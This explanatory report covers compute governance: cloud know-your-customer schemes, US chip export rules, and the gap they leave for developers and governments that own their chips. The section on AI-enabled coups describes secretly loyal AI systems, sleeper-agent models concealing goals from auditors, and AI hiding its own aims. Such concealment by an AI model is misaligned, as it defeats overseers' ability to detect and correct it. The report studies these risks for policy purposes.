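# Why checks on compute customers miss AI developers and states that own their compute

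## Why it matters who can use large amounts of compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Building the most capable models takes very large numbers of these chips, so governments have begun to care about who gets them and have responded with two kinds of rule. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea borrowed from banking, require cloud companies to identify the customers renting their chips. Export controls limit which foreign buyers can obtain the chips.

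Both rules apply when one party supplies compute to another. They do much less to constrain a company that runs models in its own data centres or a government with its own machines. How much that matters depends on what someone can do with a large stock of chips and who is likely to misuse them.

### Training, inference and how to count compute

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that uses the most compute, and notes that a developer can run many copies of a model once it is finished.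 Inference now takes a large share of developers' compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, data and money going into AI.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform during it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe a way to estimate that number from the hardware:

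operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × time in seconds

A chip's peak is the speed given in the manufacturer's documentation. Training runs fall well short of it because of delays in memory and in the network between chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% of the peak as typical for large runs, and works through the example of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020. Its training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved 30% of that, the training used about 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

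Training recent models takes far more computation. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass an estimated 10²⁶ operations, some 12,000 times the figure for iGPT-L. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that peak, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Half as many chips would do the same work in 180 days. The number of chips someone has therefore limits how much computation they can do in a given time, but does not show what they did.

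The usual unit for adding up chips of different speeds is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

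H100-equivalents are a rougher guide to inference, where memory and the links between chips also matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents alone would have missed a good part of that growth.

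### The supplier, the customer and the regulator

Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy and share them. Sastry and colleagues give this difference as one reason compute is a good place for governments to intervene.

A customer check makes use of that fact and involves a supplier with chips to rent or sell, a customer who wants them, and a regulator outside the deal. The regulator orders the supplier to find out who the customer is, watch for warning signs, and refuse or report certain customers. This is convenient for the regulator, which could never watch every user of computing but can supervise a fairly short list of suppliers. It is also feasible for the supplier, because a cloud company has to know something about its customers to bill them and can cut off a machine it rents out.

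Checks on compute customers require a supplier separate from the customer. A developer that trains a model on its own chips has no outside supplier to verify its identity or refuse it service. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably do most of their work on chips their parent companies own, as Epoch AI notes, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A supplier that rents out chips can check its customers, but if it has invested in one of them, it has a financial reason to keep serving that customer. Governments are also hard to check, because the state using the chips may be the one that writes the rules.

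Most owners of chips bought them from someone, and an export control may have applied to that purchase. But the seller applies the control only once, based on who the buyer is and where the chips are going. It does not cover what the owner does with the chips over the following years.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

This gap is serious if people who own large amounts of compute are also likely to misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by their research institute, Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case that they are. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI for a power grab, meaning to take political control outside lawful limits, and that established democracies are not safe from this.

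Forethought starts from the premise that seizing power has always required a lot of cooperation. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their office over several years, and Davidson's main example is Venezuela. Either way, soldiers have to obey or at least stay out of it, officials have to carry out orders, and everyone else has to keep working. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. Forethought identifies three risk factors.

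One risk is AI that is loyal to the leader of an institution. Employees can refuse an order, carry it out slowly, or tell a journalist about it. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer face that resistance. Forethought is most concerned about armies. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. A partly automated army could be enough for a coup, because plotters have succeeded in the past with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

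The second risk factor is secret loyalty, and the danger comes mainly from within AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might end up controlling military equipment. Researchers have produced "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but only as a proof of concept.

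The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. Forethought expects access to narrow once AI systems can do AI research, since the leading developer could then pull far ahead of its rivals. A few people with that lead might break into an army's autonomous weapons and turn them against the government. They might also build their own weapons in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. Exclusive access would also make both kinds of disloyal AI easier to obtain. A head of state could ask AI advisers how to get personally loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could use superior models to hide an AI system's loyalty from outside auditors.

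Compute matters mostly because it determines how many copies of an AI system its owner can run. Forethought assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts while using the same number of operations, and estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker. The estimate is very wide, partly because the figures it uses for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, but under any of them, more chips would allow a larger workforce. For the same reason, sharing a model widely might not end exclusive access. Forethought notes that a few people could still have the advantage if they held most of the inference compute needed to get the best results from it.

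The people best placed to exploit these risk factors already hold powerful positions. They decide whom an AI system obeys, have access to its training, or control who else may use it. Forethought therefore thinks the biggest risks come from leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It wants AI companies to have internal security strong enough to withstand their own senior executives.

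Customer checks grew out of a concern with outsiders, chiefly foreign rivals and criminals. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson argued that very few people want to kill everyone with a biological weapon and that those who do tend to have few resources, so keeping dangerous systems away from them is a reasonable plan. But many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI because of their jobs. An identity check does not stop a chief executive or a president from misusing it, because their identity is already known.

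### Doubts about the argument

Forethought acknowledges that its argument concerns AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025. Loyal and secretly loyal systems also couldn't do much harm until governments and armies were using them. Exclusive access has since come closer to reality. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a model called Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A private company was deciding by its own criteria who could use such a capability. The restriction was fairly short-lived, since Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards.

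Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also objected to Davidson that arms manufacturers have long supplied armies with the means to overthrow governments, yet neither of them could think of a manufacturer that had tried to overthrow one. Davidson replied that fighter planes need pilots, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and that armies buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the pilots. The safeguard of having several suppliers would fail only if one or a very few developers came to dominate, which has not happened so far, at least as measured by compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put five American developers at between about 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents each.

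Filan also asked why everyone else would not use AI to stop the plotters. If only a few people have access to the best systems, everyone else has worse ones. In the case of a loyal robot army, Davidson answered that opponents may have excellent AI but cannot install it on the government's machines. Their AI could give advice but would have no authority to act.

Davidson conceded that current models are too unreliable for a company to be confident of hiding a secret loyalty in one, and that somebody with a better test might expose it years later if copies of the weights survive. Davidson also thought that military systems would likely consist of hundreds of specialised programs, and that keeping them all under one hidden controller might prove impossible. These concessions weaken the argument that a company could stage a coup much more than the argument that a head of state could, because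 a head of state can demand loyal AI openly and claim a legal right to it.

A company's leaders might also hesitate because an AI system that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive can presumably hide goals of its own, and anyone who used it to take power might end up handing that power to the AI. Davidson was not convinced that this would deter people, because the company could run private tests that the system had never learned to pass, and a company already willing to sell the model has accepted some risk of this kind. But he agreed with Filan that plotters would have to get their AI into the army faster than their competitors did, and that real worry about its hidden goals would make them hesitate.

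In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. The figure is best read as one researcher's judgement, because there has never been an AI-enabled coup to base it on.

Forethought argues that safeguards might prevent most attempts to seize a country, though it admits that a leader strong enough to succeed could first remove many of them. It reasons that many would-be plotters are probably opportunists, who would act only if they already had the means. One of the measures it recommends is for AI projects to disclose who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much compute. A cloud company can tell a regulator some of this about its customers, but when a developer uses its own chips, only the developer has this information.

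## How customer checks by cloud providers work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government use what cloud companies already know about their customers to formally check the developers of the most capable models. The proposal addressed a gap in export controls, because the United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022 but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought it would cost American companies business while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They preferred checks because a provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country.

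### One customer's path through the scheme

Egan and Heim based their proposal on banking rules. US laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers and those customers' ultimate owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to a unit of the Treasury. Compute providers would have much the same duties under the proposed scheme, but they would count computing operations instead of dollars.

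A start-up that wants to rent thousands of chips to train a large language model would fall under the scheme only if its compute use was going to pass a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much, so the scheme would not affect most cloud customers. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

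The provider would normally hear about such an order before supplying any chips, because it is hard to get that many and a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team. It would then ask the start-up for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also ask for the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against official registries. The start-up would also have to explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for.

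Next, the provider would compare the start-up with the government's high-risk profiles. Warning signs might include directors with ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the current leading models need. If the start-up matched a profile, the provider would report it to the government.

A report would not automatically lead to a refusal of service. Egan and Heim expected refusals to follow from separate rules, such as a licence requirement for supplying this much compute to anyone on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. They also wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that had broken the rules.

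If the start-up passed, the provider would count its chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours it has them. This matters most for customers who start small and keep buying more. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider could check the customer's identity in time. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the check, the provider would cut it off. Egan and Heim did not expect this to happen often, because most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far exceed it.

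Egan and Heim also drew on banking to show how such a scheme can fail. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller sums, a trick known as structuring. A developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or providers. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, and a cryptographic method called private set intersection would let them find shared customers without revealing the others. Competition law might restrict such comparisons, so Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance on what providers may share. They also pointed out that banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

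### The provider's four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats identity checks as part of a larger job for compute providers, with four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting models and data from theft. Large providers have guards, firewalls and separation between customers. Heim and colleagues consider these adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Record keeping means storing information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. Providers already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

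As a verifier, a cloud provider checks what customers have told it. If a developer says it is training several small models and so doesn't have to report a large one, the provider can check whether its chip use fits that claim. A provider enforces rules by limiting or ending access, which is technically simple for a whole account. Stopping one model is much harder because the provider would have to know which model was running, which it can currently learn only by looking at the customer's code or data.

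Heim and colleagues want these duties to cover companies that use their own compute internally, and want extra scrutiny of providers with close financial ties to a developer. Egan and Heim also thought including in-house computing could be desirable, but expected the government would need new legal authority. Even if the duties covered in-house computing, a company that supplies its own compute would be checking its own statements against its own records.

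### Measuring a training run without reading the code

Providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell services designed so that the provider cannot see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues therefore looked for facts a provider could establish without seeing that data. They found two: how much compute a customer has used, and what kind of work the chips were probably doing.

Compute accounting measures how much compute a customer uses. The simplest version needs only the bill, which shows how many chips of which type the customer had and for how long. The provider can multiply the number of chips by the time and by each chip's peak speed, then adjust for the share of peak speed it assumes the customer achieved. For a closer estimate, it can read the counters that record how many instructions the chips execute, and measure power use and the flow of data through memory and between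 machines.

The threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of October 2023, shows how the sum works. It concerned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues give the requirement as about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, with the chips achieving 34% of their peak. But the H100's peak is close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip would contribute:

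10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.64 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 38,000 chips. The figure of 60,000 would be right only if the peak were about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The difference could matter because a provider that checked only orders of 60,000 chips or more would miss a customer with 40,000, who could finish the run in about 85 days.

A provider would bill 38,000 chips running for 90 days as about 82 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim's two warnings would come at about 41 million and 65 million chip-hours, or on days 45 and 72 if the chips ran without a break. These dates assume that the chips average 34% of their peak speed. If they averaged 40%, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations around day 77, when the provider's count was only 85% of the threshold and less than a week after the second warning. A provider that wants a firm upper limit on a customer's operations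 has to assume that the chips run at full peak speed, and it will then investigate some customers who are nowhere near the threshold.

Chip-hours can also overstate the size of a training run, because a developer carries out many experiments around it. Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what goes into the final training. If a customer trains for 45 days with one provider and then moves the half-finished model to another, each provider sees only half of the operations. Each can still see that the customer is using 38,000 chips, so Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the speed of computation as well as the total.

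Providers can use workload classification to find out what the chips are doing. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas a model serving the public constantly receives requests and sends answers. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this sort of information to make their services run better.

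Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a dataset of technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and classifiers trained on it identified which of ten model designs a job involved with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing, check the declarations with a classifier, and have staff review doubtful cases.

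None of the experiments involved customers trying to hide a frontier training run. Someone with a strong motive could alter the pattern of a job, though this would probably slow it down. Falsifying the number of chips and hours on the bill would be much harder, so compute accounting is more dependable than checking a job's pattern.

Neither method can show what data a developer trained on, or whether it carried out a required safety test. Some newer chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that could confirm one fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this approach promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

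### Attempts to make the checks law

In January 2021, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 because foreign hackers were renting servers from American cloud companies and moving on before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to require identity checks on the companies' foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 later covered AI. It placed reporting duties on developers and on owners of large clusters, and told Commerce to make cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

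*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposed rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 29 January 2024, would have carried out both orders. It covers almost any service that rents out processing, storage or networks, including free trials, so it is much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. Every provider would need a written customer identification programme and would have to certify each year that it had kept the programme up to date.

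Under the rule, a provider would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using any method that gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who they were. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. American providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and drop those that did not.

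The AI provision did not itself set a compute threshold for reporting. Commerce would publish the technical conditions in a later notice and update them separately. A provider that knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a model that met those conditions would have to report the training run and the customer's details. The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a whole country, after finding that they used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

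An American start-up renting the 38,000 chips in the example would have had to give its details, but the provider would not have had to verify them or report the training run. The rule also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues argued for extending the checks to domestic developers of frontier models, because their systems could be dangerous too.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025). This removed the basis for the AI training reports and for the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks rest on a separate order, Executive Order 13984, and the president renewed the national emergency behind that order in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

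There is no clear sign that Commerce has completed or formally abandoned the rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of a Commerce agenda drawn up after October 2025, does not mention it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The omission is weak evidence, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The proposal has most likely stalled.

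California came close to adopting a check that would have covered American customers as well. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would mainly have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. When a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

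The bill defined a cluster as machines with a combined peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A provider whose largest cluster had 38,000 H100s would have been exempt from the duty, even though a customer could use that cluster to pass 10²⁶ operations in three months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that its rules depended on the size and cost of models and too little on where people used them.

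### Objections on privacy, cost and competitiveness

Privacy is the most obvious worry, since the checks would give companies and perhaps governments more information about who is computing what. Egan and Heim say that their scheme relies on billing information and never requires a provider to open a customer's files. Heim and colleagues add that the checks would affect a small number of corporations, while privacy law mostly protects individuals. Providers could also keep most of the records to themselves and report only when they had reason to suspect a violation.

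These answers suit a scheme with a high threshold better than they suit the 2024 rule, which would require an individual abroad to prove their identity to rent a single small server. Commerce made one concession after commenters objected to the burden, leaving out any requirement to collect national identification numbers. It maintained that European and Californian privacy laws either did not protect the information or exempted it.

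Banks' experience suggests that compliance can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect compute checks to cost far less, because only a few large providers and their biggest customers would have to take part. Commerce estimated that the 2024 rule, by contrast, would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell cloud services. To limit the cost, Commerce proposed letting each company design its own programme and letting American resellers adopt their supplier's. Companies with an approved programme for preventing abuse could also gain an exemption from the identity requirements.

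Some commenters on Commerce's first outline of the rule, in 2021, doubted that the checks would work at all, because skilled hackers would get round them. This is a serious objection to checking every small account, where a false name and a stolen card may be enough, but a weaker one to checking a customer who wants tens of thousands of chips for months. Few customers place such orders, so a provider can investigate each one thoroughly, and Heim and colleagues suggest even commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a well-funded government could still hide behind a chain of shell companies.

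The objection about competitiveness is harder to answer. Commenters warned Commerce that foreign customers might move to cloud companies based elsewhere, so American providers would lose business and the United States would lose sight of those customers' training runs. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen over time if the United States acted alone. They hope other countries will adopt similar checks, as they did with the rules on money laundering, and suggest that Washington could ultimately withhold chips from those that refuse. Heim and colleagues warn that withholding chips could hurt the American chip industry and would work only as long as the United States and its allies made the best chips. They also doubt that governments would cooperate as readily as they have against money laundering, because some may see light regulation as a way to attract investment and others are building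 their own computing capacity.

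## How chip export controls screen buyers, and whom they leave out

Since October 2022, US export controls have required companies to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to certain buyers abroad. The licences come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that proposed the 2024 rule on cloud customers. For four years the controls covered the chips but not their use over the internet. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

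Since 19 November 2026, whether a licence is needed can also depend on who will rent the chips, so export controls now include their own customer check. That check is still triggered by chips leaving the United States, or moving or changing use abroad.

### How a licence decision works

The seller first classifies the chip, mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

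Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also be in that class if its performance is high enough relative to its area. This lower threshold makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid the control by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold and almost ten times the lower one.

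Whether a seller needs a licence then depends on the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to China, which is in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The same rule applies to Macau, which the regulations list separately. Sellers also need a licence for groups D:1 and D:4, which include the Gulf states. Most American allies are in none of these groups, so a French company can usually buy H100s for a data centre in France without a licence.

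Sellers must also check who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, they have needed a licence to supply any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this applies everywhere outside the United States. A seller would need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in France with chips that a French company could buy without one. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises sellers to trace each customer's ultimate owners, much as Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to do.

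The remaining tests concern what the buyer will do with the chips and what the seller knows about it. An otherwise unrestricted sale can need a licence if the chips are for certain military uses or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These rules generally apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller ignored the facts or avoided finding them out.

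If any of these tests requires a licence, BIS and other agencies review the application. They decide some applications case by case and review others under a presumption of denial, which means they will refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with different treatment for different groups of countries. BIS said the rule aimed to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. It would have capped the total TPP that some countries could import. It also created a control on exporting the weights of certain models.

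Chip companies and allied governments protested the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, because the rule had moved some of them to a different part of the regulations. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers was meant to clear up that confusion.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of an older provision that extends American controls to foreign-made chips produced with American technology, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This matters because manufacturers outside the United States make most advanced AI chips.

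If the Diffusion Rule had gone into force, it would have given BIS a view of large clusters in nearly every foreign country. But its chip licences would have applied only to exports, so an American company filling a data centre in Texas with chips would not have needed one.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The measure that replaced it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) stated when announcing the rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Following Executive Order 14434, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

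The rule leaves much of BIS's old position on cloud computing in place and controls the hardware instead. A supplier needs a licence to export chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. Exporters calculate the aggregate by adding up the TPP of all the chips, according to the export regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

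*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives a TPP of 15,840 for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same processing performance. The threshold in chips is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s

This threshold is very low by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while about 32,000 could do it in 90 days. Because the threshold measures capacity rather than operations, an operator can tell from its list of machines whether it is over the limit, without waiting for a customer's total operations to build up as it would under Egan and Heim's scheme.

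Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips over several such buildings. But a Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, each of which would see only its own 700 chips. The developer would struggle to train a single large model on them, since the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data. Running finished models would be easier, because separate copies of a model exchange little data.

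The licence requirement can also arise long after a sale. If an operator bought chips for local customers and later starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already providing this much before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not may face restrictions on future exports, which are Washington's main leverage over machines already abroad.

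BIS will decide these applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show users of online shops and social media, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception may be hard to enforce because the same chips can recommend videos or train a language model. An operator relying on it would have to work out what a customer was doing, which is the workload classification problem that Heim and colleagues described, and the customer might have good reason to disguise the work.

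Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements "contestable". They concern the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed, when BIS's published opinions had treated cloud computing as outside the controls. Operators may challenge those statements during the comment period.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This applies whatever the chips are for, so a Malaysian hospital group buying H100s for its own research would need a licence even if it had no Chinese customers.

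Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence for these five countries, provided that certain reporting duties are met. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports by the exempt companies, whereas the law firm Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The law firm's reading is probably safer, because the exporter would otherwise have needed the licence. An American hyperscaler can therefore build a very large data centre in Malaysia without prior approval, as long as it does not provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold.

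BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the licence requirement to have advanced chips made abroad. Manufacturers must presume that such a chip is controlled, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show that it is not.

### Sales to China that depend on the buyer's own checks

BIS had loosened its license policy ten months earlier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China and Macau. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, if they are already on sale in the United States.

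The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, the presumption of denial still applies. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get permission for H200s in Shanghai than in Jakarta.

An exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product first went on sale there. If American customers had received a million H200s, exporters could send up to 500,000 to China. That would be nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for the smallest of the five American developers it compared in December 2025.

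Estimates of how freer chip sales would affect the American lead vary widely. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, found that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce the United States' advantage in compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The result depends on how many chips China buys and how far developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips perform much faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that proposed changes to the controls could shrink the gap in chip performance they create from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Neither estimate describes the January rule exactly, because the rule limits quantities and allows any application to be refused.

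The rule also relies on know-your-customer checks inside China. An exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's procedures for stopping prohibited parties, such as military users, from accessing the chips remotely. It must send this to BIS with a list of intended remote users that are located, or have parent companies, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A recipient that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

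These duties fall on a company under Chinese jurisdiction, and the American exporter must vouch for its compliance. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The rule is much more specific about testing the chips. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The rule doesn't require an independent body to inspect the recipient's customer checks after the chips arrive.

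The checks would also reveal little about a Chinese developer that bought the chips for its own use, because the know-your-customer part of the rule applies to the buyer's customers, and the developer would have no remote customers to list. The exporter would have to confirm that the chips were not for military or weapons use, but the developer could train commercial models of any size on them.

### Diversion and the limits of enforcement

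Chips can still reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude through diversion. A company buys chips in a country where it may lawfully have them and then passes them on, or an exporter lies about where they are going.

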